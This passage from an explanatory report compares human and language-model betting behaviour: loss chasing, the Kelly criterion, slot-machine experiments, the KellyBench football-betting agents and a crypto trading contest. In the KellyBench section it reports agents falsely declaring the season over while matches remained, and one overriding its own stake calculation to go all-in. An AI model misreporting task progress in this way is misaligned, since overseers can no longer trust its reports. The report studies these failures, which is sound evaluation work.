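Another 71 people were ahead after three rolls. Those whose winnings were still on paper raised their stakes by 13 cents, while those who had collected them cut theirs by 9 cents, a significant difference. Almost everyone with paper gains staked no more than they had won, as the house money effect predicts.

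The die offers a small chance of a large win. Merkle and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 304 people in total, in which wins were smaller and more likely. They found no loss chasing and no significant difference in risk-taking between paper and realized results. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (Nielsen, 2019) reports a large experiment in which people tended to choose bets with likely small wins and unlikely large losses. Participants took more risk after gains and less after losses, and it made little difference whether the results were realized or on paper.

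The 60/40 coin is more like these later bets than the die, because a win and a loss are the same size and a win is more likely. The results therefore suggest that most people would not raise their stakes after a loss in the coin game. But Merkle and colleagues kept the same maximum stake however much a person had lost. In the die game, someone who started with the average stake of about 90 cents could double it only once before reaching the limit. A player in the coin game can stake the whole bankroll, so breaking even with one large bet stays possible for longer.

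Xu, in *A Study on Cognitive Biases in Gambling*, tested longer streaks in an online roulette game with 4,712 people. Each player received 1,000 pounds, euros or dollars of pretend money. After four random spins, the program rigged the next nine so that the player either won them all or lost them all. Unlike Martingale players, those playing in dollars, the largest group, lowered their stakes by about $8 for each further loss and raised them by about $14 for each further win. The length of the streak explained only about 3% of the variation in their stakes. Players had little reason to care about losses, since the only real money was a prize of up to £100 for one randomly chosen participant.

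### Records of real bets

Records from gambling sites show what people do with their own money, usually when the odds are against them. Wang and Pleimling measured how often players changed their stakes in six online games. In the crash games, a multiplier rises until it stops at a random point, and players must cash out before then. In the jackpot game, players bet against each other for a shared pool. The table gives percentages of bets. In the rest, the stake stayed the same.

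| Game | Raised after a loss | Cut after a loss | Raised after a win | Cut after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethcrash (crash) | 57% | 3% | 8% | 23% |
| Coinroll (dice) | 56% | 6% | 12% | 27% |
| CSGOSpeed (jackpot) | 48% | 37% | 42% | 48% |
| CSGOFast Double (roulette) | 43% | 25% | 23% | 39% |
| CSGOFast X50 (roulette) | 29% | 21% | 17% | 29% |
| CSGOFast Crash (crash) | 20% | 11% | 8% | 7% |

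After a loss, players on Ethcrash and Coinroll raised their stakes more than half the time and rarely lowered them. In the jackpot game, raises were almost as common after wins as after losses. The two crash sites, Ethcrash and CSGOFast, both offered a program that multiplied stakes automatically, but CSGOFast players raised their stakes after only a fifth of their losses, so the program alone can't explain why Ethcrash players did so more often.

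These figures count bets, so they don't show what share of players raised their stakes. A few very active gamblers could account for many of the raises. Wang and Pleimling left out Coinroll accounts with more than half a million bets, including one with over 11 million, but some of the remaining accounts could still contribute a large share of the bets.

In the Ethereum dice game that Meng and Fu studied, players also raised their stakes after losses and lowered them after wins, on average. The average increase after a loss ranged from 0.15 to 0.83 Ether across the study's four periods, when the average bet was between about 1 and 2 Ether. A few very large changes strongly affected these averages. Players could choose their chance of winning, and after a loss they raised it by one to four percentage points on average.

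One of these players always bet with a 49% chance of winning. On the third day of play, the player raised the stakes as losses built up, then won two large bets in a row and recovered much of the money. The player briefly cut the stakes, then returned to large bets and finished the day 41 Ether down. This was clearly loss chasing, although the player didn't follow a doubling rule.

By contrast, *Winning and losing in online gambling* (Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues, 2022) found that players changed their stakes after only about 2% of losses and 1% of wins. The study analysed 10.4 million rounds by 2,713 players of Mystery Arena, an online dice game in which players won about one round in five. The average stake barely moved after a loss and rose by about half a cent after a win. But players started placing their dice sooner after a loss, which may reflect an urge to keep gambling. They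 were also more likely to stop after a loss than after a win, partly because players can only run out of money by losing.

Sports bettors can change the odds as well as the stake. Xu analysed 565,915 bets that 776 customers of an online betting exchange placed in 2010, extending work that Xu and Harvey published in 2014. Among customers betting in pounds, the median stake was £18.47 after a win, £10.89 after a loss and £10 after two losses in a row. These customers chose longer odds after losses, with a median of 6 to 1 after six losses in a row, compared with about even money overall.

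Bettors can recover losses without raising their stakes by choosing longer odds. Someone who has lost six £10 bets can win back the £60 with another £10 at 6 to 1, but would have to stake £60 at even money. Suhonen and Saastamoinen (2018), in *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, found that horse-race bettors generally played safe after losses but still preferred to break even. According to a University of Eastern Finland press release, they could cut their stakes and choose odds that would bring them level if they won. The coin game has fixed odds, so a player who wants to recover several losses with one win has to raise the stake.

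Demaree, Weaver and Juergensen objected that Xu and Harvey's results could come from comparing different people. Bettors who always choose long odds lose more often, so they make up more of the group on losing streaks. Xu responded by comparing each bettor's choices over time and found that the same people chose longer odds after longer losing streaks, at least among those betting in pounds and euros. The reply covered odds but not stakes. If people who like long odds also tend to bet small amounts, the median stake would be lower after losses even if nobody changed their stake. Some bettors may also have staked less because they had less money left, as a Kelly player would.

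### Reasons to raise or lower the stake

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these changes, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Stake after a loss | Stake after a win |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy (a different result is due) | Higher | Lower |
| Hot-hand belief (a personal streak will continue) | Lower | Higher |
| Wish to break even | Higher, if a win could recover the loss | No clear prediction |
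| House money effect | No clear prediction | Higher, up to the amount won |
| Reinforcement (people repeat what has paid off) | Lower | Higher |

Xu concluded that the sports bettors believed in the gambler's fallacy, because they took longer odds after losing, as if their luck were about to turn. But Xu also pointed out that people who expect their luck to turn should bet more money after losing, and these bettors bet less. A wish to break even would better explain both choices, since a small bet at long odds can recover several losses.

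*Biases in casino betting* (2006) explains that one person can hold both of the beliefs in the table, since one is about the coin and the other is about the gambler. After three heads, a gambler may think tails is due, and after three correct guesses the same gambler may expect to guess correctly again.

Evidence for reinforcement comes from an experiment with 759 people by Angerer, Dutcher and colleagues (2021). Those who won a random lottery took significantly more risk in another lottery almost a year later. The house money effect could hardly last that long, because it depends on people thinking of their winnings as separate from their own money. Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013) studied that effect in two-stage gambles with 915 university students, and proposed in *Why are gainers more risk seeking* that people gamble more freely with winnings because losing them hurts less.

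Merkle and colleagues put the same idea into a formula. A person values a gain of *X* dollars at *X* and a loss of *X* dollars at −*λX*, where *λ* is greater than 1 because losses hurt more than equal gains please. If the person has winnings on paper, they value a loss of *X* dollars that only uses up those winnings at −*X*.

Suppose *λ* is 2 and the person considers betting $5 on heads with the 60/40 coin. Without earlier winnings, the bet is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 × 5 = −1, so the person refuses it. With at least $5 of uncollected winnings, it is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, so the person accepts. Once the person collects the winnings, they no longer count in the calculation, and the person refuses the bet again.

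Reference points can also explain why people raise their stakes after paper losses. In prospect theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. For someone already $5 down, losing another $5 hurts less than losing the first $5, while winning $5 would erase the loss. Once the person pays the loss, the reference point moves, and losing another $5 hurts as much as losing the first $5 did.

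Doubling after losses fits the wish to break even especially well, since each stake is sized to recover the losses. The gambler's fallacy would lead a player to raise the stake, but not by any particular amount. The two explanations also differ when a player sits out a few flips. If those flips all land tails, a player who commits the gambler's fallacy should want to bet more on heads, but one who only wants to break even has no new losses to recover.

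### How common doubling is

None of these studies reports what share of players double their stakes after losses, but figures from Chen and colleagues give an upper limit for one game, Mystery Arena. A player who follows the Martingale rule must change the stake after every loss. The average player changed it after only about 1.9% of losses, so at most about 2% of players could have changed their stakes every time. However, Mystery Arena is a poor game for doubling because players lose most rounds and the stake can't exceed €20. From the lowest stake of 25 cents, a player could double at most six times.

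Doubling is probably more common on the sites that Wang and Pleimling studied. Several had buttons for doubling or halving the stake, and players often changed their stakes by simple multiples like these. The researchers didn't report how often players exactly doubled their stakes after a loss. Even on Ethcrash, players didn't raise their stakes after 43% of losses, so they could have exactly doubled them after at most 57%.

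Meng and Fu looked for betting systems among gamblers who had placed more than 100 bets. The most common system was to keep the same chance of winning on every bet. They also found some gamblers who doubled their stakes, but that gamblers rarely follow any system perfectly.

Raising stakes after losses is common in some online games, but exact doubling appears much rarer. A test that counted only exact doubling would therefore miss most loss chasing, including that of the player who lost 41 Ether.

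## Experiments in which language models set their own bets

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have let a language model play the 60/40 coin game with stakes of any size, so nobody knows how a model would bet over 300 flips. The closest evidence comes from a shorter game, in which models choose among five stakes at known odds, and from slot machines, where the best choice is usually not to bet.

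### Even-money bets at known odds

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models the Cambridge Gambling Task, a psychological test of risk-taking, in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. A player sees ten boxes of two types and bets at even money on which type of box hides a coin. When six boxes are of one type and four are of the other, betting on the more common type is the same as betting on heads with the 60/40 coin. The other splits are 7:3, 8:2 and 9:1.

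The player can stake 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the current points. There are 64 rounds, and the points reset to 100 after every eight. The player is told to maximise the points in each set of eight rounds, and the total score is the sum of the results from the eight sets. Li and colleagues also tested 120 people in Xi'an, whose average age was about 18.

| Player | Usual stake on the commoner type |
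|---|---|
| o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | About 90% at all odds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 60% at all odds |
| GPT-4o | Generally below 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Typically below 30%, but higher at the best odds |
| People | Low at 6:4 (around 25%), and much higher at better odds |

Staking 25% at 6:4, 50% at 7:3 and 8:2, and 75% at 9:1 would give the fastest growth, while staking 95% every time would give the highest expected score. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the second strategy, which fits the instructions, and earned the highest scores.

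The two models' stakes would be disastrous for a player with only one bankroll. With a coin biased 6:4, staking 90% every time shrinks the typical bankroll by about 41% per bet. Two losing bets of 95% turn 100 points into a quarter of a point, which the game rounds to zero. But a ruined player in this game gets another 100 points within eight rounds, so these results don't show what either model would do with a single bankroll and 300 flips.

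GPT-4o's stakes are harder to explain, because a stake below 50% at 9:1 is too low for either goal. Li and colleagues tried 19 variations on the instructions and settings, including some that told GPT-4o to play a risk-taking or risk-averse character, but its stakes still changed little with the odds. The unaided players whom Atanasov and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, although the people in Xi'an did not.

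All five models almost always bet on the more common type, while people often failed to, especially at 6:4. Models would therefore probably make the mistake of betting on tails less often than Haghani and Dewey's players did. The study shows less about betting rules, because Li and colleagues reported stakes by odds and not by the result of the previous bet. Their figures don't show whether a player doubled after losses or staked a constant fraction.

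Several other experiments share some features of the coin game. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models bet either 25 or 75 on a coin whose bias they had learned during training, which tests whether they know the bias. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had models stake play money at even odds on other models' answers to maths and logic questions. The bettors' edge depended on their own judgement, as it did for the football bettors tested by Grady and colleagues. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on one-off risky choices, with no bankroll to manage.

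In *KALEI*, Videnov (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in about 72 short games each. One of the ten scores, for resource management, depends partly on how closely a model follows the Kelly criterion. The five best models averaged 69.4 on this score, and 14 employees of a Bulgarian IT company averaged 63.8. But the score also includes survival, drawdowns and a measure of return for risk, and Videnov did not publish the stakes. The evidence is weak, and it comes from a preprint by the company that runs the tests. Videnov had already retracted one finding after discovering that the scoring program gave every player the same number.

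### Six models on a losing slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed study of models that choose their own stakes, *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* The model started each game with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. The edge was 0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1 and the Kelly fraction was 0.3 − 0.7/2 = −5%, so a Kelly player would not bet.

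The latest version of the paper, for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, covers 3,200 of these games for each of six models. In half of them, every bet was $10. In the other half, the model could bet any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100 that it could afford. A game ended when the model chose to stop or went bankrupt.

Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt, using every combination of five optional additions: an instruction to the model to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. This made 32 prompts, and each model played 50 games with each prompt under each betting rule. Only a quarter of the prompts gave both the payout and the chance of winning, which are needed to work out that the machine loses money.

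| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with free stakes | Average free stake | Average rounds with free stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 | 7.7 |

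Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets than with fixed bets. Part of this difference comes from the design. A player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the models averaged only two to nine rounds with fixed bets.

The models also lost their money in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash often made very large bets, and about two-fifths of its bankruptcies (320 of 769) came on the first bet of the game. LLaMA made smaller bets for much longer. It staked an average of $570 in total per game and lost about $60, close to the 10% loss expected from the machine's edge.

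All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to what current models would do. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour and do not claim that a model experiences craving or withdrawal.

### Measuring loss chasing

Lee and colleagues summarised the bets with three indicators:

- Betting aggression is the average betting fraction.
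- Loss chasing is the average percentage rise in the betting fraction after a loss, counting any fall as zero.
- Extreme betting is the share of bets that risk at least half the bankroll.

All three were higher with free stakes. Betting aggression was 19 percentage points higher, and extreme betting occurred in about 20% of rounds, compared with almost none with fixed stakes. After a single loss, the betting fraction rose by an average of 58% with free stakes and 10% with fixed stakes. After a single win, it rose by 28% with free stakes but could only fall with fixed stakes.

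The 58% figure overstates how much the models raised their bets. Suppose the Kelly, flat and doubling players from the earlier example each lose $5 from a bankroll of $25. The Kelly player's loss-chasing score is zero and the doubling player's is 150%. The flat player's score is 25%, even though that player bets the same amount as before. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the score as a measure of risk exposure after a loss.

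Counting falls as zero also raises the score of any player whose stakes vary. A player who randomly picks a betting fraction of 10% or 20% each round, regardless of results, would score 25%.

If a model stakes $10 from $100 and loses, raising its betting fraction by 58% would make its next stake about $14. Doubling the stake to $20 would raise the fraction by 122%. Some stakes could still have doubled, because the average combines games in which the stake rose sharply with others in which it fell.

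Lee and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for phrases about recovering losses. In five of the six models, they found more of these phrases when the models could choose their own stakes. The search can't distinguish plans to recover losses from warnings against trying, so this isn't enough to tell whether the models were chasing losses. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1-mini mentioned the temptation to bet more after three losses, then pointed out that doing so could use up its money.

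### Why free stakes led to more bankruptcies

The first comparison did not show whether the models went bankrupt because they could choose their stakes or because they could make larger bets. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control with the same maximum stake under both rules. In one group of games, every bet was the maximum, and in the other, the model could stake any amount up to it. The control covered three models and four maximums, from $10 to $70. These are the results for $70, with all five additions in the prompt.

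| Model | Bankrupt with fixed $70 bets | Bankrupt with free stakes | Average free stake | Bet again after a first loss (fixed, free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 40% | $20.80 | 0%, 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2% | 56% | $26.20 | 37%, 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 62% | $47.90 | 57%, 98% |

Averaged over the three models, free stakes raised the bankruptcy rate at every maximum stake, by 7 to 45 percentage points. When the models could choose their stakes, they made smaller bets but kept playing. GPT-4o-mini always stopped after losing a fixed $70 bet, which left it with only $30. With free stakes, it typically lost a much smaller amount and bet again.

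The effect depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included none of the additions, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule, whatever the maximum.

In a further test, using only LLaMA, Lee and colleagues separated the freedom to choose a stake from the freedom to change it. They ran 200 games in which the model chose its stake once, and 100 games under each of the other rules.

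| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average stake | Bet again after a first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Bankruptcies changed little when LLaMA chose its stake only once or when the maximum was raised to $100, but they rose sharply when it could choose a new stake each round. Lee and colleagues conclude that this freedom causes bankruptcy by letting the model chase its losses.

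The test is good evidence that LLaMA kept betting after losses, but not that it followed the Martingale rule. The rule with the most bankruptcies had the smallest average stake, and games under it lasted about 16 rounds. A player who started at $10 and doubled the stake after each loss would have only $30 left after three losses in a row, too little for the next stake of $80. On this machine, any three consecutive rounds have a 34% chance of all being losses, so few games of strict doubling from $10 would last 16 rounds.

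The slot machine mainly tests whether a model stops. With a negative edge and a minimum bet of $5, a player who never stops will eventually go broke, whatever stakes they choose. In the coin game, the right decision is to keep betting moderate stakes, because stopping early gives up a valuable opportunity. LLaMA's persistence on the slot machine could help it in the coin game if it bet a sensible fraction of its money. GPT-4.1-mini bet small amounts and rarely went bankrupt, but the same habits could leave it with very little growth on a favourable coin.

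### Targets and information about the odds

In a second experiment, the same six models could each round either leave with their money or choose one of three losing gambles. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, the safest gamble had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times the stake, and the riskiest had a 10% chance of paying nine times the stake. All three lost an average of 10% of the stake.

When the prompt told models to set their own target, the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%. Telling them to maximise their reward made almost no difference. They also chose the riskiest gamble more often with a target, in about 40% of decisions compared with 26% to 32% without one. The bankruptcy rate rose by 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini but by only 0.3 points for Gemma.

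Having a target can justify taking more risk in a losing game, as with bold play, but not raising the target during the game. The models raised their targets in about 25% to 37% of games with a target prompt. Lee and colleagues found almost no such increases without the prompt, although models that hadn't been told to set a target often had none to raise.

Longer prompts also led to more bankruptcies on the slot machine. When the models chose their own stakes, the bankruptcy rate across four of them was 11.5% with none of the five additions and 59% with all of them. Stating both the payout and the chance of winning seems to have helped slightly, as the rate was five to eight percentage points lower than for other prompts with the same number of additions.

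Telling the models what the odds implied had a larger effect. Lee and colleagues told them that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximise the expected result. When the models could choose stakes of up to $70, this information cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15% to zero for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without this information.

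Gemini and Gemma could therefore stop when the prompt stated the conclusion, which suggests that they had failed to work it out or to act on it. LLaMA still lost everything in nearly half its games.

### What the models' internal activity adds

Lee and colleagues could examine the internal activity of LLaMA and Gemma because the developers of both models publish their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They recorded the activity just before each bet in three games and used it to predict the betting fraction. After removing the effects of the bankroll and the round number, they could predict 7% to 27% of the variation. The signal is real but weak, and a prediction rule that worked in one game did not work in another.

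The researchers then tried to change the bets. They calculated how the model's activity before unusually large bets differed from its activity before unusually small ones, and added that difference while the model was making a decision. Both models then staked a larger share of their bankroll. Removing the same pattern lowered that share by about four percentage points in Gemma and five in LLaMA. Adding the patterns that best predicted the bets had no such effect, so a pattern that helps monitor a model's risk-taking may not help control it.

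### Rich and poor characters

A model's bets can also depend on the character it is prompted to play. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. In each of up to 50 rounds, the model chose a stake or stopped. The study recorded 6,950 decisions across 150 sessions per character.

| Character | Starting balance | Instruction | Average rounds | Average stake |
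|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 | $9.64 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Achieve steady growth while managing risk | 7.8 | $22.48 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve the financial situation | 37.4 | $6.74 |

The average number of rounds for the rich character is slightly misleading because it counts the decision to stop as a round. Judging by the totals, this character placed 16 bets in 150 sessions. The poor character seems to have chosen to stop in only about five sessions, and the other sessions ended at the 50-round limit or when the money ran out.

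Dubedy relates the difference to prospect theory, treating the poor character as someone already facing a loss. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 followed its instructions, since it avoided risk when told to avoid unnecessary risk and took risks when told to take calculated ones. Each character also had a different balance, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being poor from the effects of the instruction and the balance. A fairer comparison would give the same instruction and balance to characters who differed only in their wealth outside the game.

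The poor character's median stake was $5, with a standard deviation of only $3.20, which suggests mostly small, fairly steady bets rather than doubling. An average stake of 13.5% of the starting balance would be reasonable on the 60/40 coin, but none of the three machines offered those odds.

The first machine won 50% of the time and paid even money, so it had no edge. The second won 35% of the time. The third started at 40%, and each consecutive loss raised the chance of winning the next bet by five percentage points, up to 80%. After three losses in a row the chance was 55%, so betting more was a good idea, unlike in the coin game. A larger bet after a run of losses could therefore have been correct on the third machine but a mistake on the other two. GPT-4.1 never learned the odds of any machine, and its fairness ratings for them differed by less than six points out of 100.

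## Language-model agents managing a bankroll over a long task

In the slot-machine and box games, a model only has to choose its bets. An agent with a real budget must also find bets worth making, write and run the code that places them, and keep track of its money over hundreds of steps. KellyBench, the football-betting test that the company General Reasoning released in April 2026, combines all these tasks.

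### A season of football bets

Grady and colleagues gave each agent £220 to bet with over the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each matchday, the agent saw the fixtures and odds, ran or revised its forecasting program, and bet on match results or the number of goals. It then received the results and new player statistics. A season took 500 to 1,000 tool calls (running a command or using a betting function). One run of GPT-5.4 cost about $2,000.

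The agents' goal was to maximise the long-term growth of their bankroll. The reward for each matchday was the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, so the total for a season was ln(final bankroll/£220). This rewarded agents for sizing their bets by the Kelly criterion and for staking only the compulsory penny on matchdays when they had no edge.

Five models played the season five times each.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin | Average number of bets | Log loss minus the market's |
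|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 | +0.080 |

Log loss measures forecast quality as the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the bookmakers' odds.

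Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The order of the top two models is unreliable because one football result could have reversed it. GPT-5.4's best run staked 8% of its bankroll on each bet. The bankroll rose to £496, then shrank during a long losing streak before an £8.64 bet on Arsenal against Aston Villa returned ten times the stake. That stake implies a bankroll of about £108 at the time. If the bet had lost and the rest of the season had brought the same percentage gains and losses, the run would have finished 28% down instead of 34% up. GPT-5.4's average return would then have been about −20%, behind Claude Opus 4.6.

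An agent that bet one penny on every matchday could have lost at most £1.20, about half a percent of its bankroll, and would have beaten every model's average result.

The average return also understates how bad ruin is under the reward formula. A run that ends with nothing has a total reward of minus infinity but counts as only −100% in the average, where a good run can partly offset it.

These models were current in April 2026, and General Reasoning does not appear to have published results for newer ones. The season's results may also have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0 but still followed its forecasting program, as the instructions required. Grady and colleagues found no sign that any model used recalled results to bet.

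### Stating the Kelly criterion and applying it

Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion in its reasoning, but 9 of the 25 runs used no principled rule for sizing bets. In 7 runs, which may overlap with those 9, the agent wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never called it when betting.

| Model | How it sized its bets |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% to 8% of the bankroll; one run switched to penny bets |
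| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% to 25% of the Kelly stake, though a minimum of £2 to £5 often decided the amount |
| GLM-5 | 5% of the bankroll, quarter Kelly or full Kelly, depending on the run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flat stakes or 5% to 10% of the Kelly stake; one run bet £10 each time |
| Kimi K2.5 | Mostly improvised amounts |

Ignoring the Kelly formula didn't necessarily reduce returns. GPT-5.4 discussed the formula at length but staked simple percentages instead, and it had the best average return. The Kelly stake grows with the estimated edge, so a bettor with poor forecasts stakes the most when it most overestimates its edge.

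One Claude Opus 4.6 run made such a mistake on the opening day, when Burnley, newly promoted, played the champions, Manchester City. A winning bet on Burnley returned £8 for each £1 staked, a profit of £7. Claude's program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, which makes the Kelly fraction 0.401 − 0.599/7, or 31.5%. A quarter of that is 7.9%, and Claude bet £17 of its £220.

The arithmetic was correct, but the odds implied a chance of 12.5% at most, and at 12.5% the Kelly fraction is zero. Claude also bet £6 on a draw and £5 on a low-scoring match. All three bets lost, costing 12.7% of the bankroll on one match. Quarter Kelly made the loss smaller than full Kelly would have, but it could not make a bad bet worth placing.

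Claude then rebuilt its program to rely more on the bookmakers' odds. Its bankroll recovered from a low of £135 to £219, almost exactly its starting amount.

Another Claude run, the model's most profitable, began with a test on past seasons that showed a return of 9,858%. The result was false because the program had trained on some of the test matches. Claude staked a quarter of the Kelly amount and capped its bets at 8% of the bankroll, which limited the harm its overconfidence could do.

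In Gemini 3.1 Pro's only profitable run, a coding error made the program calculate each stake from a fixed £200 instead of the current bankroll, so the winnings never compounded.

Some agents changed their stakes in response to results. One Claude run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses. A GPT-5.4 run found that its log loss was slightly worse than the market's (0.974 against 0.971) and then bet pennies on 60% of matchdays.

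Cutting the betting fraction after losses would be a mistake in the coin game, where the player knows the odds. In football betting, losses are evidence that the forecasts are poor, so a lower fraction can be sensible. Switching to penny bets was better than making a smaller cut, because an agent with no edge gains nothing by continuing to bet substantial amounts.

### Separating poor forecasts, poor stakes and tool errors

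Poor forecasts explain why the models lost money on average, but the size of the losses also depended on their stakes. A formula in the KellyBench paper implies that if a bettor stakes the full Kelly fraction based on their own forecasts, at odds without a bookmaker's margin, their log growth per bet equals the market's log loss minus their own. GPT-5.4's log loss was 0.016 higher than the market's. With that gap, a full Kelly bettor would lose about 1.6% of the bankroll per bet and 84% over 115 bets. GPT-5.4 lost only 7.9% on average, even though its odds included a margin, which suggests that its smaller stakes protected it. Kimi K2.5's gap was 0.080, at which a full Kelly bettor's bankroll would halve about every nine bets.

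The six runs that ended in ruin had different causes.

| Model | What happened | Most direct problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | It didn't check whether bets had a positive edge, and placed 13 at once on the second matchday, worth 38% of its bankroll | Choice of bets and total stake |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | It accepted bets with an expected loss of up to 10% by its own forecasts | Choice of bets |
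| Gemini 3.1 Pro | It bet £10 each time and never ran its Kelly code | Flat stakes with poor forecasts |
| Kimi K2.5 | It bet 98% of its bankroll by accident | Tool error |
| Kimi K2.5 | It bet on unlikely results, then overrode its Kelly calculation and went all-in | Stake size |
| GLM-5 | It used quarter Kelly and lasted until matchday 76 | Probably poor forecasts |

The accidental bet was £251 on Burnley against Luton. Kimi had built a forecasting program but never ran its prediction script. It sent about fifty garbled commands in a row, and one malformed call placed the bet. The bankroll was then about £256, above its starting balance. Losing nearly all of it counts as ruin by any definition, but Kimi hadn't chosen to take the risk.

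In the run where every bet was £10, the agent made the flat player's mistake of not cutting the stake as the bankroll shrank. The all-in bet is the clearest sizing failure, because Kimi had calculated a smaller stake and rejected it.

In 13 of the 25 runs, the agent failed to use the betting tools correctly at some point, and in 8 it declared the season over while matches remained. In one run, Kimi did so 39 times as its bankroll fell from £220 to £40.

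Runs in which the agents kept retraining their forecasts and revising their approach lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs in which the agents never adapted. The stronger models were also the ones that adapted, so adaptation may not have caused all of the difference.

A person with two years' experience of football forecasting had a week to build a model for the same season and finished 5.1% ahead. This bettor placed 39 bets, about a third as many as GPT-5.4. By the bettor's own probabilities, those bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall, so the profit is weak evidence of an edge. Betting on so few matches was sensible whether or not the bettor had an edge, because a bet without one loses about 5% of the stake on average.

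### Six models with $10,000 each

The AI company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a trading contest with real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies for about 17 days, ending on 3 November 2025. Nof1 instructed the models to maximise profit. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and the state of its own account, then decided whether to open, hold or close a position.

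The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on whether a price will rise or fall. These contracts allow leverage, meaning a trader can take a position larger than the money behind it. If the price moves against the trader far enough to use up that money, the exchange liquidates, or closes, the position.

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder announced.

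| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the six models lost about 30% of the $60,000. In test runs and early trading, Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini's. GPT-5 and Gemini still lost heavily despite their smaller positions. Gemini traded the most often and paid fees on each trade.

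One trade shows how a leveraged position translates into a bet. On 19 October, Claude had $10,259 and used 20× leverage to buy 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 per bitcoin. The position was worth about $67,000, or 6.5 times the account. Claude set automatic exits at $106,361 and $111,000, so it would lose about $1,030 or gain about $1,840, before fees. In effect, it staked 10% of its bankroll at odds of 1.8 to 1.

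By the Kelly formula, 10% is the right stake if the chance of reaching the higher price first is 42%. If the price has no tendency to rise or fall, that chance is about 36% and the right stake is zero. Whether to stake 10% or nothing therefore depends on a difference of six percentage points in a probability nobody knows. Claude gave its confidence as 0.72, which would call for staking 56% of the bankroll if it were a probability. Claude also held a leveraged position in another cryptocurrency, XRP, so a general fall in prices could have cost it well over 10% of its bankroll.

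The trade reached its target after almost 16 hours. Shortly before that, Claude's account held $12,296, 23% more than it started with. Two weeks later it held $5,799, less than half as much.

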